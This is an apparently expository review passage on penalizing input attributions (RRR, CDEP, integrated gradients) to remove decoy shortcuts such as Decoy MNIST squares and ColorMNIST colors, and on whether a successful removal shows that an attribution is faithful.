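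Whether this makes CDEP faster depends on the setup. On Decoy MNIST, Rieger and colleagues measured 17.1 seconds per pass over the data for CDEP, 11.2 for RRR and 4.7 without a penalty, and CDEP also used the most memory. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), Erion, Janizek and colleagues found that RRR was also faster and used less memory when they trained all layers of a large network on the skin-lesion images. They attribute CDEP's reported advantage on those images to the frozen layers and to scores computed in advance. They add that every type of layer needs its own decomposition rule, which could rule out attention-based networks. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) has since supplied rules for transformers, the main attention-based networks.

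### Scoring a group instead of its pixels

One decomposition scores a whole group, such as the sixteen pixels of a decoy square. The result need not equal the sum of the pixels' separate scores. Suppose part of a network responds only when two neighboring pixels are both bright:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(p_1) - \text{ReLU}(p_1 - p_2).$$

When both brightnesses are zero or more, $z$ equals the smaller one. With $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0.8$, the output is 0.8. There are no biases, so a group's score is the output with everything outside the group set to zero. Pixel $p_1$ alone scores $1 - 1 = 0$, and $p_2$ alone scores $0 - 0 = 0$. Together they score 0.8.

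A penalty on the contextual decomposition scores of single pixels would therefore leave this detector unchanged, but a penalty on their gradients would change it, because the slope of $z$ with respect to $p_2$ is 1. The gradient is correct here, since darkening $p_2$ to zero would reduce the output to zero. The contextual decomposition score of $p_2$ instead measures how much the pixel contributes without its neighbors.

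### Decoy MNIST and ColorMNIST

Rieger and colleagues compared the penalties on two sets of altered digits, using a network with two convolutional layers and then fully connected layers. The table gives average test accuracy over thirty runs. Expected gradients is a variant of integrated gradients that uses many reference images.

| Dataset | No penalty | CDEP | RRR | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
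| Decoy MNIST | 60.1% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| ColorMNIST | 0.2% | 31.0% | 0.2% | 10.0% |

All three penalties nearly eliminated the effect of the gray patch. The attributions they penalize are defined differently, and the earlier examples show that they can disagree about a feature. Success on Decoy MNIST therefore can't show which of them describes a network best. Rieger and colleagues call the task relatively simple because the patch is always in a corner and doesn't overlap with the digit.

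In ColorMNIST, the decoy is the color of the digit. Each class has its own color in training, and the colors are inverted in the test images. Without a penalty, the network scored far below the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, because the inverted colors are misleading, not just uninformative.

A mask that marks locations cannot train the network to ignore only a digit's color, because the color and the shape occupy the same pixels. Masking those pixels would also train the network to ignore the shape. Masking one of the three color channels has the same problem, because the channel contains the digit's outline as well as part of its color.

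Rieger and colleagues instead penalized the contextual decomposition scores of single pixels. A lone red pixel has a color but no shape, so a network that classifies it confidently must be using color. Shape appears only in combinations of pixels, and the penalty did not apply to their joint scores. To save computation, they sampled the pixels for each batch from the places where digits usually appear.

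CDEP raised accuracy to 31.0%, which is well above guessing but far below the 97.2% on Decoy MNIST, so the network probably still relied on color for many of its answers. Singh and colleagues likewise wrote in 2021 that the method only partially diverted the network's focus from color. Accuracy increased with the strength of the penalty.

Rieger and colleagues report that the network penalized with expected gradients reached 10.0% accuracy only when it gave the same prediction for every image, so this figure isn't a partial recovery. Such a network uses neither color nor the digit. A useless model can therefore have both low attribution to the decoy and low reliance on it, which is why accuracy has to recover as well.

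RRR left accuracy at 0.2%. The two-pixel detector suggests one reason. The gradient of a single pixel combines the effects of color and shape, so a strong penalty on individual gradients discourages detectors of shape along with detectors of color. Pushing these gradients to zero is therefore the wrong goal for this task, but RRR's failure here does not show that gradients are an inaccurate measure of what the network uses.

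### Skin lesions and planted words

The skin-lesion data contain 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images. Rieger and colleagues located the colored patches automatically by dividing each image into regions and selecting those whose color differed from typical light skin. They then trained the last layers of VGG16, a large network pretrained on ImageNet. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random malignant image a higher malignancy score than a random benign one.

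| Training | AUC, test images without patches | AUC, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| No penalty, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.86 |

CDEP's gain is small, and AUC is a poor measure of reliance on the patch. If the absence of a patch made every patch-free image look more suspicious by the same amount, their ranking and the AUC on them would stay the same. The improvement on patch-free images may mean the network learned more about the lesions. Changing the patches and recording the predictions would test reliance more directly.

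The penalty also addresses only shortcuts that someone has masked. Rieger and colleagues noticed that rulers appear in roughly 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones, and that the networks had learned to use them both with and without CDEP.

The text experiments are more like Decoy MNIST because the experimenters planted the signals. They trained an LSTM on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and tested it on reviews without the planted association.

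| Planted signal | No penalty | CDEP |
|---|---|---|
| "text" in every positive review, "video" in every negative one | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "a" only in positive reviews, "the" only in negative ones | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "she" only in positive reviews, "he" only in negative ones | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The articles affected 27% of the reviews and the pronouns about 2%, so the last row covers only test reviews that contain one of the pronouns. CDEP helped in all three cases, but probably did not remove the effect entirely. For comparison, Murdoch and colleagues reached 87.2% on the standard version of the dataset with a different LSTM. In the text experiments, Rieger and colleagues compared CDEP only with an unpenalized network, so the results don't show how input gradients would have done.

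### From a failed penalty to a claim about gradients

Rieger and colleagues concluded from RRR's failure to improve the AUC on the skin lesions that "penalizing gradients is not helpful in penalizing higher-order features". They added that the penalty even impeded the learning of relevant features.

The training conditions make this hard to accept, because the network may have trained badly. Memory limits restricted RRR to batches of 16 images, and the loss became undefined when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was above 0.00001. Rieger and colleagues otherwise used a rate of 0.01 for this task, a thousand times larger. They acknowledge that these constraints prevented a wider search of the settings.

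The AUC on all test images supports that explanation. If RRR had trained the network normally but left it relying on the patches, the AUC should have stayed near the unpenalized 0.93, since the patches still help on those images. The drop to 0.86 is a general loss of performance, which suggests that either the optimization went poorly or the penalty damaged useful features. The experiment can't distinguish the two.

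It is also unclear why the patch should count as a higher-order feature, meaning one that depends on a combination of pixels. The patch is a large colored area that a location mask can cover, much like the square on which RRR reached 99.0%. ColorMNIST is better evidence for the claim, since the relevant distinction there is between single pixels and combinations. But it supports only the narrower claim that zero gradients on single pixels are a poor target when the decoy and the signal share the same pixels.

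Heo and colleagues later found the opposite on their version of Decoy MNIST, where the decoy fills half of the image. RRR reached 72.5% and CDEP 14.5%, slightly below the 15.1% of an unpenalized network. By the same reasoning, this result would count against contextual decomposition. They also trained a smaller network from scratch on the skin lesions, where accuracy on the worst-performing group was almost the same for RRR (60.2%) and CDEP (60.9%).

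This comparison is also uneven, because Heo and colleagues tuned weight decay for RRR but not for CDEP, though they chose $\lambda$ for both penalties from the same four values. They attribute CDEP's poor result on the digits mainly to the much larger decoy. For the skin lesions, they point to the lack of a pretrained network.

Accuracy on this dataset depends heavily on the settings. When Heo and colleagues varied $\lambda$ for RRR, accuracy was 39.2% at $\lambda = 5$, 64.1% at 10 and 49.1% at 20. A researcher who tried only $\lambda = 5$ would have judged input gradients much less effective than one who tried 10.

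The CDEP penalty was useful in combination with another method, though it scored only 14.5% alone on the same dataset. Heo and colleagues also trained networks on images in which an algorithm had altered the masked pixels to cause as much error as possible. This training gave 67.6% by itself and 84.8% with the CDEP penalty added.

### What a failed removal can show

A penalty removes a decoy only if four conditions hold. The optimizer must find weights that lower the decoy's attribution, lowering that attribution must reduce the network's reliance on the decoy, the network must learn the genuine signal instead, and the mask or target must separate the decoy from that signal. Test accuracy can stay low if any of these conditions fails, but only the link between attribution and reliance concerns the quality of the attribution.

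The network's architecture can also cause decoys to re-emerge. Zhang, Williams and Toni warn in *Training with Targeted Activation Penalties (TAPs)* that this may happen in deep convolutional networks when methods rely on annotations of the decoy. They penalize the network's internal activations to prevent it.

Even a perfectly accurate attribution could fail as a penalty. Suppose the score was the share of images whose predicted class changes when a program repaints the decoy square. This measures reliance on the decoy almost by definition. But tiny changes to the weights hardly ever change a predicted class, so the derivative of the score is zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent could not use the penalty to reduce the model's reliance on the decoy.

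Measuring the penalized attribution after training helps explain a failure. If the attribution on the decoy is still large, the penalty did not lower it enough, and the attribution may correctly reflect the network's reliance on the decoy. If the attribution is close to zero but repainting the decoy still changes the predictions on the same images, the attribution is wrong about those images, and lowering it was not enough to remove the reliance. An accuracy figure such as RRR's 0.2% on ColorMNIST does not distinguish between these cases.

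A failed removal is therefore evidence against a particular combination of penalty, network, target and settings. It is evidence against the attribution as a training signal if the attribution fell and removal still failed across a wide search of settings. It is evidence against the attribution as a valid explanation only if the network is also shown to rely on the decoy at inputs where the attribution is low.

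### Other attributions in the loss

Expected gradients is the closest alternative to RRR. Erion and colleagues define the score of feature $i$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

where $x'$ is a random training image and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Averaging gradients between $x'$ and $x$ can reveal a feature whose gradient at $x$ is nearly zero. Integrated gradients does something similar from one reference, but usually needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per image. Erion and colleagues found that a single random sample per training step was enough for the penalty, because the errors average out over many steps.

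Grad-CAM's map is coarser, so a penalty on it applies to the model's use of whole regions rather than individual pixels. In 2019, Selvaraju and colleagues used a related loss that penalizes the model for ranking regions differently from people. In 2021, Shao and colleagues replaced the gradient with influence functions, which estimate how a change to the training data would affect the model. Heo and colleagues left Shao's method out of their comparison because its code was not public and it was hard to reimplement.

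*Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a subset-based attribution method that divides an image into regions and repeatedly selects the region that adds the most support for the prediction. The user marks where the evidence should be, usually the object. One loss lowers the support from the top-ranked region if it lies outside the marked area, and another limits how much support later regions outside the area can add. Both losses apply only at intervals, and only to images the model already classifies correctly.

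Chen and colleagues argue that earlier penalties were limited by attributions that did not reflect the evidence the model actually used. On one collection of photographs, their method raised the accuracy of CLIP, a large pretrained image model, from 60.8% to 65.5%, compared with 60.3% for RRR. On a second collection, it scored 79.7%, the same as ordinary fine-tuning. These photographs have no planted decoy, and the method changes the form and timing of the penalty as well as the attribution. The gain on the first collection therefore can't be credited to a more faithful attribution alone.

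## The argument from a removed decoy to a valid attribution

A penalty can fail to remove a decoy even though its attribution is accurate. Whether it can also remove a decoy using an inaccurate attribution matters just as much. If it can, restored accuracy on Decoy MNIST is weaker evidence for input gradients or contextual decomposition than it appears.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that divide the credit for one prediction among the input features. Citing RRR and CDEP, they write that successfully steering a model away from known confounders can validate the attribution method used in the penalty. They add that such experiments do not replace tests on the finished model, so they treat a removed decoy as one kind of evidence among several.

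### Four premises

Written out in full, the inference is:

1. The unpenalized network relies on the decoy.
2. The penalized network does not rely on the decoy.
3. The attribution penalty caused the difference.
4. The penalty would not have caused it unless the attribution tracked reliance.

Therefore the attribution is valid.

The original experiment gives very good evidence that the unpenalized network relied on the square, since it scored 55% while the same design scored 96% on plain digits. The penalized network scored 96%, which is good evidence that it mostly did not rely on the square, although a network can have low attribution on the decoy in its training images and still rely on the decoy elsewhere.

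The causal premise is less secure than it first appears. Ross and colleagues kept the architecture and weight decay the same and changed only the penalty, but the penalty combines an attribution with a mask. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) got larger gains by using masks to alter the training images than by penalizing attributions.

The conclusion depends most on premise 4, which has the least support. Premise 4 is about what would have happened with an attribution that did not track reliance, and an experiment with one successful penalty includes no such attribution. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) gives some reason for caution, because training lowered the explanation loss of its text classifiers without much sign that they relied on different words. "Tracked" is also vague, and the conclusion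 depends on what it means.

### What the original authors assumed

Both of the main papers on these penalties treat faithfulness as a reason to expect the penalty to work, and neither offers this argument as a proof of faithfulness. Ross and colleagues argue that if "explanations faithfully describe a model's underlying behavior", then constraining them should improve that behavior. Ross repeats the sentence in his 2018 thesis. Rieger and colleagues introduce their loss with the words "Assuming a truthful explanation method".

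The argument works backward from the decoy's removal to the conclusion that the explanation was faithful. It is deductively invalid because something else could have led to the removal.

Ross and colleagues call their explanations faithful in their abstract and again when they discuss limitations. They support this claim with the fact that a gradient is by definition the slope of the model and with comparisons against LIME on networks they had already trained, not with the removal of a decoy.

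Rieger and colleagues come closer to the reversed argument. Accuracy on ColorMNIST rose as they strengthened the penalty, which they took as "implying that CDEP meaningfully captured and penalized the bias towards color". "Penalized" describes the training, but "captured" is a claim about the attribution. Singh and colleagues were more careful when they presented the same experiment a year later. They headed it "Towards reality check", where a "reality check" is evidence that an interpretation faithfully captures some notion of reality.

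### The inference at its strongest

The argument is stronger as a claim about coincidence. In the RRR loss, the mask multiplies the gradient, so the mask can influence the network's weights only through the gradient. If the gradient were unrelated to the square's effect on the output, it would be surprising for a penalty on the gradient to remove that effect.

The penalized network stopped relying on the square but still classified the digits with 96% accuracy, so the penalty cannot have worked by damaging everything the network had learned. If lowering the score reduces reliance by degrees, accuracy should also improve gradually as the penalty gets stronger, at least until the penalty dominates the cross-entropy, and this is roughly what happened on ColorMNIST.

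An experimenter could further strengthen the case by repainting the square on individual test images to see whether any predictions still depend on it. They could also train control networks with the same masks but a deliberately inaccurate score, to see whether the accuracy of the attribution mattered. If penalizing the real attribution removed many kinds of decoy and penalizing the inaccurate score removed none, the natural explanation would be that the real attribution responds to what the network uses.

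The argument at least starts from a change in the network's behavior, which a decoy-randomized test measures. This makes a removed decoy better evidence than a tidier heat map. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) rejects the weaker argument from a change in the maps. Akter and colleagues trained a network on brain scans with a loss that encourages its Grad-CAM map to move with the image when the image is flipped or cropped. The share of the map's total inside the tumor rose from 11.17% to 18.01%, but when they altered the scans in the order given by the maps, one measure of faithfulness improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

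### Two kinds of validity

Even this stronger argument does not establish which property the success supports. Let $a_\theta(d,x)$ be the attribution that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives to feature $d$ of image $x$, and let $r_\theta(d,x)$ be the network's reliance on that feature.

Training-signal validity concerns a single feature across successive versions of the network. It requires that as training lowers $a_\theta$ on the decoy, $r_\theta$ on the decoy falls too.

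Explanatory validity requires that, within one network with $\theta$ and $x$ fixed, the features the prediction relies on get high scores and the others get low ones.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that makes explanatory validity testable. An attribution is faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance if its scores predict the effects of those interventions within the tolerance. If the interventions mask part of the input, the model must also have been trained on masked inputs. If a network classifies a 7 as a 3, a faithful attribution would have to predict how much the output changes when someone repaints the square and when someone erases part of a stroke. The training loss doesn't check either prediction.

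Three of CDEP's four authors had already made a similar distinction in *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019). It defines descriptive accuracy as the degree to which an interpretation method objectively captures what a model has learned, and distinguishes this from predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the data. It also suggests that researchers might use interpretations to raise predictive accuracy "independently of any other benefits of interpretations". A method could therefore be useful for repairing models without accurately describing what they have learned.

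### Penalizing the weights from the corner pixels

A score can remove the decoy without explaining any prediction. Take the perceptron from the original experiment, with 784 pixels feeding 50 units in the first hidden layer, and let $W_{jd}$ be the weight from pixel $d$ to unit $j$. Score each pixel by the total size of its outgoing weights:

$$s_d = \sum_{j=1}^{50} W_{jd}^2.$$

Now put this score in the loss in place of the input gradient, with the same masks:

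$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\,s_d.$$

The penalty applies to the 64 corner pixels, and so to 3,200 of the 39,200 first-layer weights. If $\lambda$ is large, training drives those weights close to zero, which removes the decoy's influence with little effect on digit classification. Test accuracy should recover much as it did with RRR.

By the inference from a removed decoy, $s_d$ would be a valid attribution, even though it doesn't depend on the image. A 7 that the network classifies correctly gets the same 784 scores as a 7 that it classifies as a 3, so the scores can't explain the mistake.

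The scores can also misrepresent a pixel's effect on the network's output. Suppose a pixel feeds two hidden units with a weight of 3 each, the units have the same bias and no other inputs, and the output subtracts one unit from the other. The pixel's score is $3^2 + 3^2 = 18$, but the two units always cancel, so changing the pixel never changes the output.

The penalty still works because it relies only on the meaning of a zero score. A score of zero guarantees that the network ignores the pixel, and training pushes the score toward zero. An explanation also requires the nonzero scores to be right, so a pixel with a score of 18 must matter more than one with a score of 2.

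Multiplying each score by the pixel's squared brightness makes the list of weights look more like an explanation of an image. The resulting map, $x_d^2 s_d$, differs from image to image and picks out the strokes of the digit and the gray square. A penalty on this map still shrinks the corner weights, because every square has a brightness of at least 30. In the example with two canceling units, a bright pixel still gets a high score even though it has no effect.

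There is a theoretical reason why an unfaithful score can help. In *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) define an explanation as any function that takes a model and an input and returns a vector. They consider the model $h$ that makes the fewest errors on $n$ labeled examples while violating a constraint on its explanations by no more than $\tau$ on average. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error on new data satisfies

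$$\text{err}(h) \;\le\; \text{err}(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon}) + 2R_n(\mathcal{H}_{\tau+\varepsilon}) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon}$ is the best model that meets a slightly stricter constraint, and $\mathcal{H}_{\tau+\varepsilon}$ is the set of all models that meet a slightly looser one. $R_n$ measures how easily the models in a set can fit random labels, and $\varepsilon$ accounts for checking the constraint on a limited number of examples. A constraint helps when it greatly shrinks the set of candidate models without excluding the good ones. No term in the bound measures whether the explanation is faithful.

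The bound applies to new data drawn from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't predict accuracy on a decoy-randomized test. Pukdee and colleagues also distinguish their constraints, which depend on particular inputs, from constraints on the size of the weights, and the corner-weight penalty constrains the size of the weights. But the reasoning still applies. To remove a decoy, a score needs to be zero for at least one good network and well above zero for the networks that use the decoy, which is much less than explanatory validity requires.

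### Penalizing an edge detector

An edge detector scores each pixel by how sharply brightness changes around it. It uses only the image, so its scores are the same whichever network is in training. If $E_d(x_n)$ is the score of pixel $d$ in image $n$, the penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\,E_d(x_n)^2,$$

which is a constant. Its derivative with respect to every weight is zero. Gradient descent takes exactly the steps it would have taken without the penalty, however large $\lambda$ is, and the perceptron ends up at 55% again.

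This failure shows that putting the map into a loss distinguishes an edge map from an attribution. An edge map could otherwise pass for a good explanation, because it would outline the gray square, the region that the unpenalized network relies on. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows that edge detectors produce images strikingly similar to the output of some attribution methods, and concludes that visual inspection cannot tell the two apart.

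The model-randomization check catches the same fault with less work. The experimenter replaces the network's weights with random ones and sees whether the map changes. An edge map doesn't change, so it fails. Sarpong and Commey describe this check as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass it and still be uninformative. The corner-weight score is one such method. It passes because it changes whenever the first-layer weights do, and it also removes the decoy.

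A removed decoy therefore rules out little more than maps that ignore the model and scores that depend on parts of the model unconnected with the decoy. The test can also rule out an accurate score that gradient descent can't use, such as the share of images whose predicted class changes when someone repaints the square. Rieger and colleagues note that other differentiable interpretation methods could replace contextual decomposition in their loss. The corner-weight score is differentiable, unlike the share of changed predictions.

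### Where the location of the decoy comes from

When an attribution map highlights a decoy in a trained network, it locates sixteen of 784 pixels. In the RRR loss, the mask supplies that location. The attribution has a value at every pixel, and the mask discards 768 of these values before the program computes the penalty, so a successful penalty does not show that the attribution can locate the decoy.

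The discarded values could be anything without changing the result. A score could equal the input gradient inside each square and a random number everywhere else. It would produce the same loss as the input gradient at every step, so with the same starting weights and order of images it would train the same network. The decoy would still be removed and test accuracy would still return to 96%, but the map would be mostly noise as an explanation of why the network classifies the image as a 7.

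The choice of mask can determine which rule a network learns. Ross and colleagues generated artificial images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colors, in two classes that a network could tell apart by either of two rules. In one class, the four corner pixels all had the same color and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colors. In the other class, neither was true. Without a mask, the network consistently learned the rule about the corners. With a mask over the corners, it learned the rule about the top row.

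Both rules were correct, so nothing in the images or gradients marked one of them as the decoy. The person who drew the mask chose which rule to treat as the decoy. The mask also gave the network information that it would otherwise have had to learn from labels. With a mask over everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask.

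The same dependence means a bad mask can do harm. Rieger and colleagues warn that wrong or biased targets will produce a wrong and biased model, even if the attribution is perfect.

One variant of the method uses the attribution to find the decoy. When no mask was available, Ross and colleagues trained an ordinary network, computed its input gradients on the training images, and masked every pixel whose gradient was at least a chosen fraction (often 0.67) of the largest one. They then trained a new network with those masks. On Decoy MNIST, one round recovered the accuracy on plain digits.

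This is better evidence of explanatory validity than a success with supplied masks, because the new penalty would have missed the square if the ordinary network's gradients had been large only on irrelevant pixels. But it doesn't show whether gradients describe the penalized network. The evidence is also fairly coarse, because a mask can work if it covers enough of the square, even if the gradients rank the remaining pixels badly. After several rounds, the networks began to use the squares again in some cases.

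### How far a success should change the odds

Since the inference fails as a deduction, premise 4 is best read as a claim about probabilities. What matters is how often a penalty removes the decoy when its attribution has explanatory validity, compared with how often it does so when the attribution lacks it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{valid}\mid\text{removed})}{P(\text{invalid}\mid\text{removed})} = \frac{P(\text{valid})}{P(\text{invalid})}\times\frac{P(\text{removed}\mid\text{valid})}{P(\text{removed}\mid\text{invalid})}.$$

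The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Nobody has measured it for Decoy MNIST, so the table uses invented numbers to show how much the final odds depend on it. The table starts from even odds that an attribution is valid.

| Valid attributions that remove the decoy | Invalid attributions that remove the decoy | Likelihood ratio | Probability of validity after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
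| 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 83% |

In the first row, a success is almost no evidence that the attribution is valid, even though valid attributions hardly ever fail. Repeating the experiment adds evidence slowly, since it would take 29 independent successes at a ratio of 1.06 to match one at a ratio of 4.75. Successes on similar decoys are also not independent. If penalizing an invalid attribution removes one gray square because the perceptron can zero its corner weights, it will probably remove the next one for the same reason.

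The starting odds also matter. Someone who gives an attribution method a 10% chance of being valid should raise that to about 35% after a success in the last row, which still leaves the method more likely invalid than valid.

A single success rate for invalid attributions also hides differences among them. Suppose that, before the experiment, a map has a 50% chance of being valid, a 25% chance of ignoring the model like an edge detector, and a 25% chance of depending on the model but explaining its predictions badly. Let the success rates be 95%, 0% and 90%, respectively. A success raises the probability that the map is valid to 68%, but almost all of the increase comes from ruling out the edge detector, which alone would raise it to 67%. The odds of a valid map against one that depends on the model but explains its predictions badly rise only from 2:1 to 2.1:1.

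That comparison matters for published methods. Input gradients, expected gradients and contextual decomposition all depend on the model, so a decoy isn't needed to tell them apart from edge detectors. Rieger and colleagues removed the decoy on Decoy MNIST by penalizing each of the three. But penalizing the corner-weight score would probably work on the original perceptron too, even though that score is not an explanation. Decoy MNIST is therefore probably closer to the first row of the table than to the last.

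A different decoy could raise the ratio. If the square could appear anywhere in the image, penalizing the weights from every pixel it might cover would also weaken the network's use of the digit, so the corner-weight score would no longer remove the decoy cleanly. Accurate attributions might also fail more often on this task, but the test would still be useful if inaccurate ones failed much more often. For example, success rates of 40% for accurate attributions and 8% for inaccurate ones would again raise the probability that an attribution is accurate from 50% to 83%.

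## Low attribution at the training points and reliance elsewhere

A gradient penalty can be exactly zero on every training image even when the network uses the decoy for every prediction. The shape of the learned function determines how much a zero gradient at those images limits the effect of changing the decoy to other values.

### A step with flat ends

Suppose a decoy $d$ equals 0 in every training image of one class and 1 in every training image of the other, and affects the network's output through

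$$s(d) = 3d^2 - 2d^3.$$

This function rises from 0 at $d=0$ to 1 at $d=1$. Its slope, $6d(1-d)$, is zero at both points and reaches 1.5 halfway between them.

If the network's raw score is $10s(d)-5$ for the second class and 0 for the first, the second class gets a probability of 0.007 when the decoy is 0 and 0.993 when it is 1. The network classifies every training image correctly using only the decoy. Its gradient on the decoy is zero at every training image, so the RRR penalty is also zero, however large $\lambda_1$ is. On test images where $d$ is 0 or 1 at random, accuracy drops to 50%, but the gradient on the decoy is still zero for every image. Both kinds of validity fail here, because the network still relies on the decoy when the attribution is zero, and the attribution does not reveal that reliance.

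Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat a zero of this kind as a violation of an axiom they call sensitivity. Under this axiom, if an input and a reference differ only in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Erion and colleagues call the same problem saturation and list it as a drawback of RRR.

Integrated gradients avoids the problem by adding up the slope along the whole path from the reference to the input. For $s(d)$, with a reference of 0, the attribution at $d=1$ is

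$$(1-0)\int_0^1 6\alpha(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 1,$$

which is exactly the change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the attributions of all the features always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference, a property they call completeness.

Attribution methods that integrate along a path can also miss a model's reliance on a decoy. Suppose the model's output is $4d(1-d)$, where $d$ is the decoy's brightness. The output is 0 when the decoy is black ($d=0$) or white ($d=1$), and 1 when it is mid-gray ($d=0.5$). With a black reference, integrated gradients assigns the white decoy zero attribution, although repainting it mid-gray would raise the output by 1.

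An attribution method that explains a model better can still work worse as a penalty. In a benchmark on synthetic data, Erion and colleagues kept the features each method rated as most positive and replaced the rest with averages. Integrated gradients scored 3.67, plain gradients 0.10 and random attributions 0.03, where higher is better. But when Heo and colleagues penalized integrated gradients on their half-image version of Decoy MNIST, test accuracy reached only 26.7%, compared with 72.5% for RRR. One possible reason is that integrated gradients multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from the reference. If the reference is black, the penalty on a dark decoy is weak even when the slope is steep.

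### How smoothness extends the reach of a gradient

The function $s(d)$ avoids the penalty because its slope changes quickly. If a function's second derivative never exceeds $H$ in size, its slope at a distance $t$ from a flat point is at most $Ht$. A function that is flat at both 0 and 1 can then change by at most $H/4$ between them. To change by 1, it needs a second derivative of at least 4 in size somewhere, and that of $s(d)$ reaches 6. If a network's second derivative stayed below 1 in size and its gradients were zero at both training values, switching the decoy would change the output by at most 0.25.

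In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) prove a general version for networks with many inputs. If the norm of the matrix of second derivatives never exceeds $H^*$, the gradients at two inputs differ by at most $H^*$ times the length of a path between them. They also bound that norm by products of the norms of the layers' weights, so weight decay lowers the bound. They wanted to protect heat maps against tiny malicious changes to an image, but the result also limits how fast the gradient can move away from its value at a training image as the decoy changes.

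Networks made of ReLUs have creases instead of smooth curves, and the trade-off is similar. The function

$$2\bigl[\text{ReLU}(d-0.25) - \text{ReLU}(d-0.75)\bigr]$$

is flat at both decoy values and makes the full step between them. Leaving out the biases, the smallest possible sum of squared weights for these two hidden units is 8. The single unit $\text{ReLU}(d)$ makes the same step with a sum of 2, but its slope at $d=1$ is 1, which the penalty detects. Weight decay therefore makes it expensive to keep using the decoy while flattening the function at the training images. Without weight decay, the flat-ended step costs nothing extra.

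### Zero gradients in a Gaussian process

Heo and colleagues prove a related result for Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and fitting it to data narrows the distribution to functions that agree with the data. Their example has two features, a relevant one $x_1$ and a shortcut $x_2$. The similarity between the function's values at two inputs depends on their distance apart:

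$$k(x,\tilde{x}) = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{2}\frac{(x_i-\tilde{x}_i)^2}{2\theta_i^2}\right).$$

The length scale $\theta_i$ is roughly how far feature $i$ has to move before the function can change much. Heo and colleagues give $1/\theta_i^2$ a gamma distribution with mean $\alpha/\beta$, so a small $\alpha/\beta$ means long length scales and smooth functions.

They then fit the process to the labels and to one extra fact per training point, that the slope with respect to $x_2$ is exactly zero there. This is what RRR would achieve if its penalty reached zero. Their first theorem states that moving the shortcut by $\delta$ still changes the fitted function by

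$$f(x+[0,\delta]^\top) - f(x) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\bigl(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\bigr),$$

where $\Theta$ means "grows in proportion to". The change increases with the size of the move and with $\alpha/\beta$, so the only way to make it small everywhere is to make the function very smooth.

The theorem is more reliable as a guide to how the deviation scales than as a strict bound. The proof multiplies inequalities by fitted coefficients that can be negative, which would reverse the inequalities, and a lower bound on a signed difference is not very informative when the right-hand side is negative. Still, the theorem's practical message agrees with the curvature argument. Heo and colleagues also analyze a two-layer ReLU network whose gradients on the shortcut are zero at every training point. In that network, the deviation scales with the distance moved times the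 sum of the squared weights, which weight decay reduces.

Ideally, the function would be smooth only along the shortcut. A Gaussian process allows this because each feature has its own length scale. Ordinary weight decay acts on the whole network, so it also flattens the response to the genuine signal. The penalty on a perceptron's corner weights avoided that flattening, but nothing similar would work for the half-image decoy, where every pixel belongs to the decoy in some images and to the digit area in others.

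A small network trained on points in a plane illustrates the problem. The horizontal coordinate determines the class, and the vertical one is irrelevant. With RRR and no weight decay, the decision boundary runs almost vertically past every training point, as the penalty requires, but it curves in the gaps between them, so a change in the vertical coordinate can still change the predicted class. Strong weight decay straightens the boundary. A method that trains on altered inputs produces a nearly vertical boundary without weight decay.

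### Training on perturbed decoys

That method belongs to a family that changes the masked pixels during training and requires the network to give the right answer anyway. With $A_n$ for the mask of image $n$, $\ell$ for the cross-entropy and $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel, the loss is

$$\sum_n\left[\ell\bigl(f(x_n),y_n\bigr) + \mu\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\bigl(f(x_n+\epsilon\odot A_n),\,y_n\bigr)\right].$$

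The second term is the worst error the network makes when each masked pixel can move by up to $\kappa$, and $\mu$ sets its weight. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so Heo and colleagues test three substitutes:

- Avg-Ex adds random noise to the masked pixels several times and averages the errors.
- PGD-Ex searches for the worst change with seven steps of projected gradient descent. The search may miss the true maximum.
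- IBP-Ex uses interval bound propagation. It carries the range of possible pixel values through the network layer by layer, which gives a range for each class score that is certain to contain every true value. It then trains on the lowest score for the correct class and the highest scores for the others, which may overstate the true maximum.

These methods don't compute attributions. PGD-Ex uses input gradients to search for an image with high prediction error, but its loss contains only the prediction error on that image.

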